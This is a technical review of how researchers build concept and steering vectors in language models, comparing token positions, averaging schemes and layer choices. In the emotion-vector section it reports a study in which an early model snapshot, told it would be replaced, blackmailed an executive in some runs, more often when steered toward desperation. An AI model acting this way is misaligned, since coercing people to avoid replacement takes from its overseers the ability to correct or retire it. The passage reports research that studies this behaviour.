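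The causal test added each of 35 vectors, some with positive and some with negative correlations, to the activations at the tokens of half the activities, then had the model choose again. The better a vector's readings had predicted high ratings, the more steering with it raised them, with a correlation of 0.85 between prediction and effect across the vectors. This pattern should not appear if the vectors only detected something that accompanies preference.

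Much of this agreement may reflect how pleasant each emotion is, since pleasantness correlated at 0.76 with how well an emotion's vector predicted preference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the vectors distinguish good feelings from bad ones than that each vector represents its own emotion. The steering was also strong, at half the typical length of the residual stream, so some of the change in the ratings may have come from the model losing track of the activity. When steered with "blissful" at the same strength, Claude responded to a request to describe defrauding the elderly by writing about brightening someone's day, without mentioning fraud.

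A second experiment avoids both problems. In one blackmail scenario, an early snapshot of the model learned that a new system would replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of only 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Pleasantness alone cannot explain these results, because adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail.

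### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) averaged over text that the model itself generates. Their persona vectors represent character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. According to *Steering at the Source* (2026), the model answers 20 questions under five pairs of instructions, producing 200 replies. One instruction in each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it. Each reply is represented by the average activation over all its tokens, and the persona vector is the difference in means between the two sets of replies.

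A sycophantic reply may flatter the user in one sentence and omit an awkward fact in another, so it makes sense to look for the trait across the whole reply. A vector taken from the last token of the prompt, which comes right after the instruction and the question, may partly represent having received the instruction. Using reply tokens reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because those tokens can also attend to the instruction. The procedure also depends on the model following the instruction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) filters the replies before averaging, and states that the difference in means needs this filtering to recover a meaningful direction.

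Several later papers kept the reply average. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses it for 53 traits, including a clinician's empathy and tendency to reassure too soon. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) leaves any reasoning the model writes before its answer out of the average. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes vectors from the prompt average, the reply average and the last token of the prompt, but uses only the reply average in its experiments. The method's popularity is therefore not much evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

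### Generated text compared with prompts

Wang, Isola and Cheung compared the options in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, each with an instruction to imagine the scene, and had it write 128 tokens for each. The language model received no images, but an image model, DINOv2, turned them into vectors for comparison. If the language model's vectors capture what the captions describe, captions of similar images should have similar vectors.

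To measure this, the researchers took every pair of captions i and j and computed the dot product K(i, j) of the two caption vectors and the dot product L(i, j) of the two image vectors. After centring both tables of numbers, they computed

alignment = sum of K(i, j)·L(i, j) / √(sum of K(i, j)² × sum of L(i, j)²)

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables.

The average over the generated tokens scored 0.410, and the best single generated token scored 0.291. Taking the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens gave 0.351, and weighting the tokens by attention gave 0.293. The average over the prompt's tokens scored only 0.184, about the same as the best individual tokens near the end of the prompt.

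Causal masking, which prevents each position from using later tokens, is a possible explanation. All the prompts begin with the same instruction, so the activations at those first tokens are identical for every caption and contain no information about the scene. The activations at the first words of the caption reflect only part of it. An average over the prompt mixes these positions with later ones that reflect more of the caption. Every generated token comes after the complete caption, so the activations at even the earliest can draw on all of it.

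The arguments for using the last token and for averaging are partly compatible. Within a prompt, information collects towards the end, as supporters of the last token argue. Once the model is writing, the information is spread over many positions, so averaging recovers more of it. Persona vectors belong to the second case. The emotion vectors fall between the two, because the model reads the stories as input, but the average starts at the 50th token, which excludes the positions with the least context.

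Other measures give similar results, though the result for prompts is less clear. The table shows how much the ten nearest neighbours of each caption overlap with those of its image, the average rank of the first correct neighbour (lower is better), and how well groups of similar captions match groups of similar images.

| Vector for each caption | Shared neighbours | Rank of first correct neighbour | Agreement of groups |
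|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of generated tokens | 0.121 | 21.0 | 0.095 |
| Mean of caption tokens | 0.078 | 34.4 | 0.040 |
| Last caption token | 0.062 | 43.8 | 0.045 |
| Last generated token | 0.029 | 65.3 | 0.006 |

Averaging over the caption's tokens works better than using its last token for finding neighbours, but slightly worse for grouping. The last generated token does worst throughout, but this is not evidence against using the last token of a prompt, because the 128th token is just where the researchers stopped the model, often in the middle of a sentence. The size of the advantage for generated text is uncertain because the main comparison uses the final layer, and Wang, Isola and Cheung report that prompt tokens do best at intermediate layers.

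### Is the gain only an effect of averaging?

Averages vary less than single activations, and this alone might raise an alignment score. To test this, Wang, Isola and Cheung added random noise to the averaged vectors 100 times, which imitates single tokens that are noisy copies of the average. The noise lowered the alignment when captions were matched to their own images. When the researchers shuffled the images so that the captions no longer matched, the vectors without noise scored no higher than the noisy ones. Averaging therefore does not raise the score on this measure when there is no real correspondence to find. The researchers used a corrected version of the measure because an older one gave higher scores to noisy or mismatched data.

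The control rules out an artefact of the measure, but it does not establish why averaging helps. The researchers believe that different tokens hold complementary information, but averaging would also raise the alignment with correctly matched images if every token were a noisy copy of the same vector, because it would remove noise. A second set of images provides better evidence for complementary information. The researchers had the model write about three regions of each image separately, and mixing the three resulting vectors gave higher alignment than any one of them. Mixing three runs on the same caption also raised alignment, but cancelling noise could account for that gain. Either explanation would justify averaging when building a prototype, because cancelling noise is one of the purposes of averaging.

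### What averaging costs

Generating text takes more computation than reading a prompt, and errors in the text affect the average. When Qwen3-14B processed text written by a weaker model, OLMo3-7B, averaging over more tokens improved alignment at first and then reduced it. In one example, OLMo3 was given a caption about the Poolbeg power station in Dublin and wrote that the station was in Ontario. Wang, Isola and Cheung suggest that later tokens containing such errors conflict with what Qwen3 has learned. Averaging over more tokens could also make prototypes worse when they are built in one model from another model's text.

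Averaging can also blend things that the model represents separately. Sofroniew and colleagues built further vectors from dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. At the same tokens, the vector for an emotion in the person speaking was nearly at right angles to the vector for that emotion in the other person. Averaging over a whole conversation would blend the two, so researchers have to decide whose emotion to measure before choosing the tokens. They also have to decide how many early tokens to leave out. Starting at the 50th token suits a paragraph, but many prompts have fewer than 50 tokens.

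The most general cost is dilution. Suppose a concept adds α to the activation at m of a text's T tokens and nothing at the others, and each token has independent noise of standard deviation σ. The average over all tokens contains a signal of α·m/T and noise of σ/√T, so its signal-to-noise ratio is

(α / σ) × (m / √T)

A single token that contains the concept has a ratio of α/σ, so averaging does better only if the concept is present at more than √T tokens, which is more than ten in a text of 100. If the concept appears at five, the average has half the ratio of one well-chosen token, and correlated noise would lower it further. However, it is difficult to know which single token to choose.

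Dilution matters less when building a prototype than when applying it. Averaging over 1,200 independent stories reduces the remaining noise by a factor of about 35, which can make up for a weak signal in each story. A researcher trying to detect the concept in one new text can average only over that text's tokens, so a moment of fear in a long, calm message may go undetected.

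## What direct comparisons of token positions show

Researchers have mostly tested last-token methods and methods that average over many tokens on different models, texts and tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. A few experiments change only which tokens are used. In the largest, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) built steering vectors for 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B (*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*). For some concepts, moving the reading position by one token changed the success rate from about 75% to 9%.

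### Four tokens at the end of every prompt

The 512 concepts fall into five classes: fears, moods, personas such as Albert Einstein, experts in particular fields, and "topophiles", people who love a particular place. For each concept, the researchers took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and asked the model for its thoughts on them. Half of the prompts began with a prefix that called for the concept, such as an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The concept vector is a direction that separates activations on prompts with the prefix from activations on prompts without it.

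Every prompt ends with the same four template tokens: a marker that opens the header of the assistant's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The researchers built vectors from each of these tokens, scaled them to length one, and added them at every token in layers 2 to 32. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the steered model's answers to five questions fitted the concept. The table shows the average percentage of answers judged to fit.

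| Token | Fears | Topophiles | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average | Average, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 | 49.4 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 | 24.3 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 | 42.1 |
| Line break (last token) | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 | 40.0 |
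| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 | 74.4 |

All columns but the last use a recursive feature machine (RFM), which trains a non-linear predictor to tell the two sets of prompts apart and takes the direction to which its output is most sensitive. The last column uses a plain difference in means, whose success also depends heavily on position. Its vectors for fears succeeded 72.5% of the time at the opening marker and 5.9% to 6.7% of the time at the other three tokens.

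Token positions rank differently for moods than for fears. For moods, the closing marker and the line break did best, and the opening marker did worst. With RFM, the literal last token did not perform best in any of the five classes.

These results weaken one argument for using the last token. All four tokens come after the prefix and the statement, so under causal masking each can attend to everything that varies between prompts. The differences must come from what the model stores at each position. For a fear, simple methods find a vector that steers well at the start of the header but not one token later.

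The steered answers suggest a possible reason. With a vector for fear of bacteria built at the closing marker, the model answered a question about the scariest thing in the world by describing a shudder and a never-ending nightmare, but it didn't mention bacteria. With tokens chosen by the attention rule described below, it named tapeworms in contaminated water. For the mood "overjoyed", a vector from the opening marker led to a calm description of a beach, while the chosen tokens led to an ecstatic answer in capital letters about Bora Bora. In these selected examples, the later template tokens hold the manner of the coming reply, and the opening marker holds more of its subject. That would make sense if the last tokens are mainly used to produce the next few words, because a mood affects the opening of almost any reply and a fear of bacteria affects few. However, vectors for experts don't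 fit this explanation, since they did worse at the opening marker than at the closing one even though an expert's field, such as number theory, is also a subject.

For each question, the researchers tried several steering strengths and kept the best score, so a high percentage means that at least one strength worked, and a single fixed strength might do worse. They took the strengths from an earlier study of the same concepts, *Toward Universal Steering and Monitoring of AI Models* by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), which used the closing marker. These strengths probably favoured the closing marker if they favoured any token, but it still did far worse than the opening marker for fears and topophiles.

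Models can also encode related concepts at different positions in a single prompt. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) locate harmfulness at the end of the user's request and refusal at the end of the whole prompt, after the template tokens.

### Choosing a token at each layer

If the best token can differ between layers, four tokens and 32 layers allow 4³² combinations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so nobody can test them all. Davarmanesh and colleagues use attention as a guide instead. At each layer, they calculate how much of its attention each token t gives to the prefix in prompt x:

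a(t, x) = A(t, 1) + A(t, 2) + … + A(t, P)

Here A(t, j) is the attention weight from token t to the j-th of the P prefix tokens. The chosen token is the one with the highest maximum value of a(t, x) over all prompts with the prefix. Only the prefix carries the concept, so a token that attends to it strongly should take in more of the concept.

The rule most often picked the opening marker for fears, and the closing marker or the line break for moods. These choices match the table, although the rule does not use steering results. The rule raised the average success rate to 78.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best fixed token and 49.3% for the closing marker.

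Choosing one fixed token for each class of concept, and using it at every layer, would give most of this gain. With the best token for each class in the table, the average would be 73.5% with RFM and 67.0% with the difference in means, though a researcher would have to know the results in advance to choose those tokens. For the experts, however, no fixed token exceeded 54.7%, while the rule reached 78.6%, so the best token must vary between individual experts, between layers, or both.

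The rule is sensitive to whether it uses a token's largest attention to the prefix in any prompt or its average over prompts. For example, a token that gives the prefix half of its attention in one prompt and almost none in the others has a higher maximum but a lower average than a token that gives it a fifth in every prompt. When the researchers used the average, success with the difference in means fell from 74.4% to 66.3%, and for topophiles from 77.3% to 42.9%. They also tried choosing the token whose activation the prefix changed most, which helped less than choosing by attention.

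Attention to the prefix is only an indirect sign that a token holds the concept. The line break could get the concept from the opening marker without attending to the prefix, and the rule would then underrate the line break. The method also needs a short passage that carries the concept, which stories used to build a prototype don't have, because a concept such as fear or joy is spread through the text.

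### What soft labels and the choice of layers add

A prefix affects some prompts more than others. An instruction to act as someone who is afraid of snakes matters for a question about the model's greatest fear, but hardly at all for one about the colour of the sky. The usual training method labels every prompt with the prefix as 1 and every prompt without it as 0. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the 1 with a soft label, the attention a(t, x) from the chosen token to the prefix in that prompt. The average for RFM rose from 78.2% to 94.8%, and the average for linear regression rose from 50.8% to 83.5%. They tried more steering strengths with soft labels than with ordinary ones, but giving the ordinary labels the wider range left their average at about 78%, so the extra strengths do not explain the gain.

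For a difference in means, the closest equivalent to soft labels would be a weighted average in which each prompt with the prefix counts in proportion to a(t, x). This simple change to the prototype recipe is worth testing, but soft labels do not help in every model. They raised the average from 74.7% to 83.0% in Llama-3.3-70B but lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5% in Llama-3.1-70B. With three times as many prompts, soft and hard labels performed about equally in Llama-3.1-70B.

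To choose layers, the researchers test whether the chosen token gives the prefix more attention than expected by chance. For each attention head, they shuffle the token's attention weights among earlier positions 500 times, leaving out the prompt's first token because it attracts attention whatever the text is about. A head counts as significant if fewer than about 1% of the shuffles put as much attention on the prefix as the real weights do. Each layer's "concept enrichment score" is the number of significant results averaged over heads and prompts.

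They then steered 25 concepts using only the k layers with the highest scores, or only the k with the lowest, for every possible k. The high-scoring layers worked much better. But in Llama-3.1-8B, steering all the layers worked best, so selecting layers does not contribute to the 94.8%. In Llama-3.3-70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, and steering roughly half of them worked almost as well. The scores in Llama-3.1-8B were highest in layers 5 to 20. In the larger models, only a small share of layers scored highly, and these were mostly early layers in Llama and later layers in Qwen.

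### Averages over texts and replies

The experiment with four template tokens did not test an average over many tokens, which is the main alternative to the last token. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, compared the two directly. For each of 12 languages, they built a vector from strings of six solved maths problems by subtracting activations on the English version from activations on the version in that language. They then used the vectors to help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a common difficulty, answering a question in another language when the solved examples are in English.

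Without steering, the model answered 61.0% of the questions correctly. Vectors averaged over all tokens raised this to 65.9%, and vectors from the last token lowered it to 59.9%. Random vectors of the same length as the averaged ones gave 62.4%, which is also better than the last-token vectors. Averaging did better in 11 of the 12 languages and tied in Japanese. The test sets are small, with one question worth about 1.2 percentage points in each language, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

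The comparison still disadvantages the last token. Only the questions in these maths problems change language, and the reasoning that leads to each answer is in English in both versions, so the last token follows a stretch of English even in the Swahili text. If the text had ended with a question in Swahili, the last token's activation might have held much more information about the language. Kirtane and Huang attribute the result to language being evident throughout a text, while the last token is sensitive to punctuation and position. Their explanation is plausible, but a text that ended in the target language would test it better.

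The researchers also varied where they added the vector. Adding it to the English examples gave 64.8%, to the question 63.9%, to the whole prompt 63.7%, and to the boundary between examples and question 63.2%. In this study, which tokens they built the vector from made more difference than which tokens they added it to.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared positions within the models' replies. They collected replies to real users' questions and had GPT-4o-mini label whether each one expressed a value such as security or tradition. They then took the difference in mean activations between replies that expressed the value and replies that didn't. They did this for ordinary replies and for replies the models wrote when instructed to prioritise the value. The table shows how much steering with each vector at the same strength changed the models'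 scores on a standard questionnaire about values.

| Model and replies | All tokens | First five | Middle five | Final five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | +2.43 | +2.10 | +0.13 | +0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructed | +2.84 | +2.29 | +0.81 | +1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | +1.42 | −0.12 | −1.41 | −1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructed | +1.88 | +0.62 | −1.76 | −1.20 |

Han and colleagues conclude that information about values is spread over the whole reply. The full average did best in every row, but it also includes more tokens, which may partly explain its advantage. Only the three five-token windows differ in position alone. Of these windows, the first five tokens did best in all four rows, followed by the final five and then the middle five. The questionnaire may favour the start of a reply because it calls for a short answer straight after the prompt, so the vector is applied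 close to the positions it was built from. A test with long answers could give a different result.

The negative numbers for Llama are harder to interpret. A vector can lower the score because it points the wrong way, or because the chosen strength is too great for that vector and disrupts the model. Testing a range of strengths would help distinguish these explanations. Testing an average over five tokens scattered through the reply would show whether the full average does better because it covers the whole reply or just because it uses more tokens. Wang, Isola and Cheung also found that an average over generated text did better than any single token, in a test that didn't involve steering.

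### Recipes for an injected concept

Differences in token position also complicate research on whether models can detect concept vectors added to their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors for concepts such as "bread" and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Later studies have adapted the experiment to open models, but they build and apply the vectors in different ways.

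*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the activation at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about bread", counting template tokens as part of the prompt, and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated words. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) uses the text "Here is a word: bread" and averages activations over the word's tokens. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the tokens of the prompt. The table lists some other differences.

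| Study | Tokens read | Model and layer | What a strength of 4 adds | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macar and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | Gemma3-27B, layer 37 | Four times the raw vector, whose average length is 4,664 | Model reports 38.2% of injections, with no false alarms |
| Rubin and colleagues | The word's own tokens | OLMo 3 32B, layer 0 | A vector four times as long as a typical activation | Model picks the altered sentence out of nine 89.6% of the time |
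| Hahami and colleagues | All prompt tokens | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 2 | A vector of length 4 | Model picks the altered sentence out of ten up to 88% of the time |

The studies used different tasks and layers and defined "strength" differently, so these figures don't show that Gemma is worse than the other models at noticing injections. The choice of layer alone can make as much difference as the apparent gap between the studies. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 and changed nothing else, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

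The choice of token also limits the choice of layer. Before the first layer, the activation at a template token is the same for every concept, so subtracting the baseline leaves a zero vector. In the first few layers, a vector built at the last token may still contain little information about the concept, whereas activations at the word's own tokens identify it from the start. Rubin et al. and Hahami et al. obtained their best results in these early layers, so repeating their experiments with vectors from the last token would not be a fair comparison.

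The method used to build a concept vector may hardly matter when the model only has to locate a strong injection, because it can evidently locate a large disturbance whatever that disturbance represents. Half of the trials that Rubin and colleagues ran used random directions in place of concept vectors. Overall accuracy was 89.6%, so the model must have been right on at least 79% of the random trials, even if it was right on every trial with a concept vector.

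The recipe could matter more for which concepts a model detects. Gemma always reported an injection of "garlic" but never one of "silk". Macar and colleagues found that the direction separating the vectors it detected from those it missed promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and suppresses words such as "confused" and "ambiguous". At the last token of the prompt "Tell me about garlic", the model is about to begin an explanation, so the vectors may partly represent how readily it can explain a subject. If so, some of the differences between garlic and silk come from the recipe, and the model might detect different concepts if the vectors were taken from the words' own tokens.

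The studies also reach different conclusions about whether a "yes" shows that the model detected an injection. In Llama, Hahami and colleagues found that an injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. At the strongest setting in layer 0, the shift towards "yes" was 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and 3.22 for the control questions. Macar and colleagues argue that a general shift towards "yes" cannot explain detection in Gemma. The difference may come from the models or from the vectors, which also differed between the studies. No experiment has yet put both kinds of vector into both models.

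Studies also add the vector to different tokens. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add it to the closing words of the prompt, "Trial 1: What do you detect?", while Rubin and colleagues add it to one sentence in a list. Singh and colleagues found that steering only the prompt in Gemma-3-27B had no effect on replies to neutral requests such as "tell me something", so for this model they also steered the generated tokens. A model may therefore fail to report an injection because the vector had little influence where the researchers put it.

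### What the best position depends on

It is well established that the best token depends on the concept, at least for steering in Llama-3.1-8B. Fears and moods need different tokens, and the effect is far too large to be noise. The evidence that the best token also depends on the layer is weaker. With RFM, the attention rule clearly beats the best fixed token for a class only among the experts. Even there, the rule can choose a different token for each concept as well as for each layer, and the published averages do not separate the two effects.

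Whether the best token position depends on how a vector is used has hardly been tested, because the experiments on template tokens, languages and values all judged vectors by steering. A vector that works well for steering need not work well for probing. Han and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers on the same activations as their value vectors. The classifiers detected the values very accurately, but steering Qwen2.5-7B with their directions raised the questionnaire score by only 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for the difference in means. They compared methods of fitting a direction, but token positions could also differ in how well they suit each use. For probing, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion readings at the colon tracked the coming reply much better than readings at the user's final punctuation. This suggests that the right token depends on whether the researcher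 wants to know about the message or the reply.

One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would take the same texts and the same baseline, and compute a difference in means at each template token, at the last token of the user's message, over the whole message and over the reply. They would also average over small, equal numbers of tokens from each region, to separate the effect of position from that of averaging more tokens. To isolate the effect of the layer, they would test one layer at a time. For the four template tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, that takes 4 × 32 = 128 vectors per concept, which is manageable. They would test how well each vector detects the concept in new texts and steers new replies, tuning the steering strength on separate questions. They would also use several prompt wordings, in case a ranking of positions holds for only one wording.

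If one position or average ranked near the top for most concepts in both probing and steering, researchers could adopt it as a standard. If the ranking changed with the concept but stayed the same across layers, they could use a small validation set to choose one token position per concept. A ranking that changed between probing and steering would be harder to work with, because a prototype that detects fear well would then be the wrong one for steering a model toward fear.

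## One layer or a range of layers

A researcher can compute a concept vector at every layer, so a model with 32 layers gives 32 vectors. Many researchers keep only one, either from the layer where the concept separates best from the baseline or from a depth fixed in advance. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, fixed theirs at about two-thirds of the model's depth. Other researchers argue that a concept takes shape over many layers and that any single layer shows only one stage, so they use information from a range of layers.

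The two views are hard to compare, because "combining layers" can refer to four different computations with very different results.

### Four ways to combine layers

Number the layers in the range from 1 to m, and write v(ℓ) for the concept vector at layer ℓ and |v(ℓ)| for its length. A raw average adds the vectors as they are:

r = (v(1) + v(2) + … + v(m)) / m

Averaging each text's activations over the layers first, and then building the prototype, gives the same vector.

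A unit average scales every vector to length one before averaging:

u = (v(1)/|v(1)| + v(2)/|v(2)| + … + v(m)/|v(m)|) / m

A layer set keeps the vectors separate and uses each one only at its own layer. To steer, the researcher adds v(ℓ) to the activations at layer ℓ, for every layer in the range. To compare concepts A and B, the researcher computes their cosine at each layer and averages the results:

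(cos(vA(1), vB(1)) + … + cos(vA(m), vB(m))) / m

A combined score turns each layer into a detector and merges the readings. If s(ℓ) is the projection of a new text's activation at layer ℓ onto v(ℓ), then

score = w(0) + w(1)·s(1) + … + w(m)·s(m)

The weights w can be equal or learned from labelled texts. Some researchers instead concatenate the activations of several layers and train one linear detector on the resulting vector. This also produces a combined score, but the directions and weights are learned together.

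Suppose the concept vector is (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0, 10) at layer 20. The two are at right angles, and the later one is ten times as long. Their raw average, (0.5, 5), points in almost the same direction as the layer-20 vector, with a cosine of 0.995 with that vector and 0.10 with the layer-10 vector. Scaling each vector to unit length before averaging gives (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

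Suppose a text expresses the concept, so its activations contain (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0, 10) at layer 20. The table shows how much of this signal each method detects.

| Direction used | Signal at layer 10 | Signal at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 0.10 | 9.95 |
| Unit average | 0.71 | 7.07 |
| Each layer's own vector | 1 | 10 |

Only the methods that use each vector at its own layer pick up the whole signal. Even then, a combined score that weights the layers equally would depend mostly on layer 20, so the readings need rescaling. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains detectors for sabotage, divides each layer's activations by their typical length. If that length were 20 at layer 10 and 200 at layer 20, both signals in the example would become 0.05.

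The unit average gets worse as the range widens, unless the vectors are similar. If every pair of layers has cosine c, the unit average has the following cosine with each layer's vector:

√((1 + (m − 1)·c) / m)

For eight layers, this is 0.96 when c is 0.9, 0.75 when c is 0.5, and 0.35 when c is 0. So whether averaging over layers makes sense depends on how much the vectors lengthen and change direction with depth.

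### Why activations grow and directions rotate

The residual stream is a running total, so it tends to get longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if each layer adds an independent random vector of length one, the expected squared length after L layers is L, so the length is about √L. To change the total substantially, a layer must then add a vector of similar length, about 5 after 25 layers, which makes the total longer still. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that growth is also faster when a layer's output points partly along the existing stream.

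This growth does the model little harm because, in the usual design, each layer rescales its input before processing it. The next step therefore depends far more on the activation's direction than on its length, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves an upper limit on activation size that rises exponentially with depth, so the design permits very rapid growth but doesn't require it. The pace also varies within a model. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that layers' contributions, relative to the stream, drop sharply near the middle and stay small until the last few layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several newer designs that limit the growth. A raw average over the same range can therefore weight the layers differently in different models.

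Growth can also rotate a concept vector without erasing anything. Suppose the vector at an early layer is v, and later layers add a vector w at right angles to it. The later concept vector is v + w, and since v·(v + w) = |v|²,

cos(v, v + w) = |v| / |v + w|

If the vector becomes ten times as long in this way, its cosine with the original falls to 0.10, even though it still contains all of the original. A cosine of exactly zero, as in the worked example, would mean later layers had also cancelled the original.

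In measurements, concept vectors often rotate quickly from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) builds steering vectors for risk-taking in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The absolute cosine between vectors two layers apart is about 0.5, and at eight layers apart it is close to chance. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), on steering vectors and reasoning, reports a similar decline for difference vectors in a 28-layer model. The vector at layer 2 has a cosine of 0.55 with the one at layer 3, 0.23 with layer 7 and 0.10 with layer 15. Growth in length alone is unlikely to explain these declines. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.5 over two layers would mean that the vector doubled in length every two layers, which is a factor of 128 over 14 layers. Later layers probably also cancel part of what earlier layers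 added.

One of the risk-taking vectors rotated less. It was built from replies the model generated in character as a risk-taker or a cautious person, and it still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 with its counterpart 14 to 16 layers away. The way a vector is built may affect rotation as much as the concept does. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) argues that vectors from different depths are comparable because every layer adds to the same residual stream. In Gemma-3 12B, three of its vectors, built from prompts with different cues, had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another although they came from layers 12 to 41. In a second comparison, a vector from layer 3 aligned with none of the others.

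Steering tests also show some continuity between layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) takes a direction that a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many reusable directions, found at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B. Adding this direction at earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. This is partly expected, because a direction added to the residual stream at an earlier layer is still there at layer 28 unless the layers in between remove it.

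### What an average over layers preserves

An average over layers can be useful for comparing concepts even if it resembles no single layer's vector. Suppose a researcher averages the unit vectors of concepts A and B over the same m layers and compares the results. The dot product of the two averages is the mean of m² products, one for each pairing of an A vector with a B vector. Only m of these compare the two concepts at the same layer. If vectors from different layers are all at right angles, the remaining products are zero, and the cosine of the averages equals the mean of the same-layer cosines.

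Real vectors do not meet these conditions exactly. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, averaging the vectors across layers before comparing them gave a result that differed by a factor of about eight from comparing them at each layer and averaging the comparisons. The paper attributes the difference to rotation and uses same-layer comparisons, which is the safer choice. But the calculation shows that rotation alone would leave the two results equal, so something else must contribute. Unequal vector lengths could contribute, as could same-layer cosines that are positive at some layers and negative at others.

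Averaging vectors across layers causes more trouble in steering, because the model has to respond to the vector itself. If eight layers' vectors are at right angles to one another, their unit average has a cosine of only 0.35 with the concept's direction at each layer. Most of the added vector is then unrelated to the concept at that layer and may have effects of its own. A layer set avoids this problem by using a separate vector for each layer.

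### Concepts that separate at several depths

If a concept separated clearly at one depth, there would be little reason to look beyond it. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured separation at every layer of 35 models, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The seven concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, order in time, sentiment, negation and moral valence, each with 250 pairs of texts that Henry read at the last token. Separation at layer ℓ is

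S(ℓ) = |μ₊(ℓ) − μ₋(ℓ)| / √((V₊(ℓ) + V₋(ℓ)) / 2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the texts with and without the concept, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances within each group. Later layers have longer activation vectors, and dividing by the spread keeps that length alone from counting as better separation.

The curve often has more than one peak. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the curve for order in time peaks at layers 4 and 12. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48, the curve for credibility peaks at layers 9 and 45. Henry counts an average of 2.20 regions per concept and model, though the number depends on what counts as a peak. The main count includes any rise of at least 0.5% of the maximum. Raising the threshold to 10% reduces the number of regions for the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL from ten to seven, one per concept.

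Where there were several peaks, the shallow and deep vectors differed considerably. The average cosine between them ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. By the formula above, the unit-length average of two such vectors would have a cosine between 0.75 and 0.84 with each. Henry leaves open whether the peaks are two separate encodings or two stages of a single direction that gradually rotates.

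These figures come from the second version of the paper, from August 2026, which retracts several claims in the first. It lowers the average number of regions from 3.4 to 2.20 and withdraws the description of the change between peaks as an abrupt phase transition. It also withdraws a claim about how instruction training shifts concepts between layers. None of the seven predictions that Henry published before running the analysis was confirmed. Three failed outright:

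- Intervening in the middle of a region was not the most effective choice.
- Concepts did not form in a consistent order across models.
- Shallow peaks were no closer than deep ones to the vectors for individual words.

Of the other four, one proved untestable, one was inconclusive, one had too small a sample to count as a test, and Henry left one for later work.

One limit of the method is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the texts for the seven concepts. The causal tests are also partly circular, because they remove the same direction that defines separation and then measure how much separation is left. When Henry tested the effect on the models' next-word predictions instead, intervening at the peaks worked no better than intervening at matched control layers. The evidence that separation can peak more than once is much stronger than the evidence that each peak has a distinct function.

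Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), tests the single-layer view more directly, with 29 models and 17 concepts. Within a region, the vectors at the first and last layers had a mean cosine of only 0.285. Noise explains little of this change, since estimates from two separate halves of the texts agreed at 0.970 in most of the models checked. Vectors at the start of a region are probably noisier than those used for this check, however. Henry then removed the concept's direction either at the peaks or just after each region, and measured the separation left at the final layer. Removal at the later layers worked better in 341 of 493 cases. But it worked better than removal at other layers of matched depth in only 263 of 493, which is close to chance.

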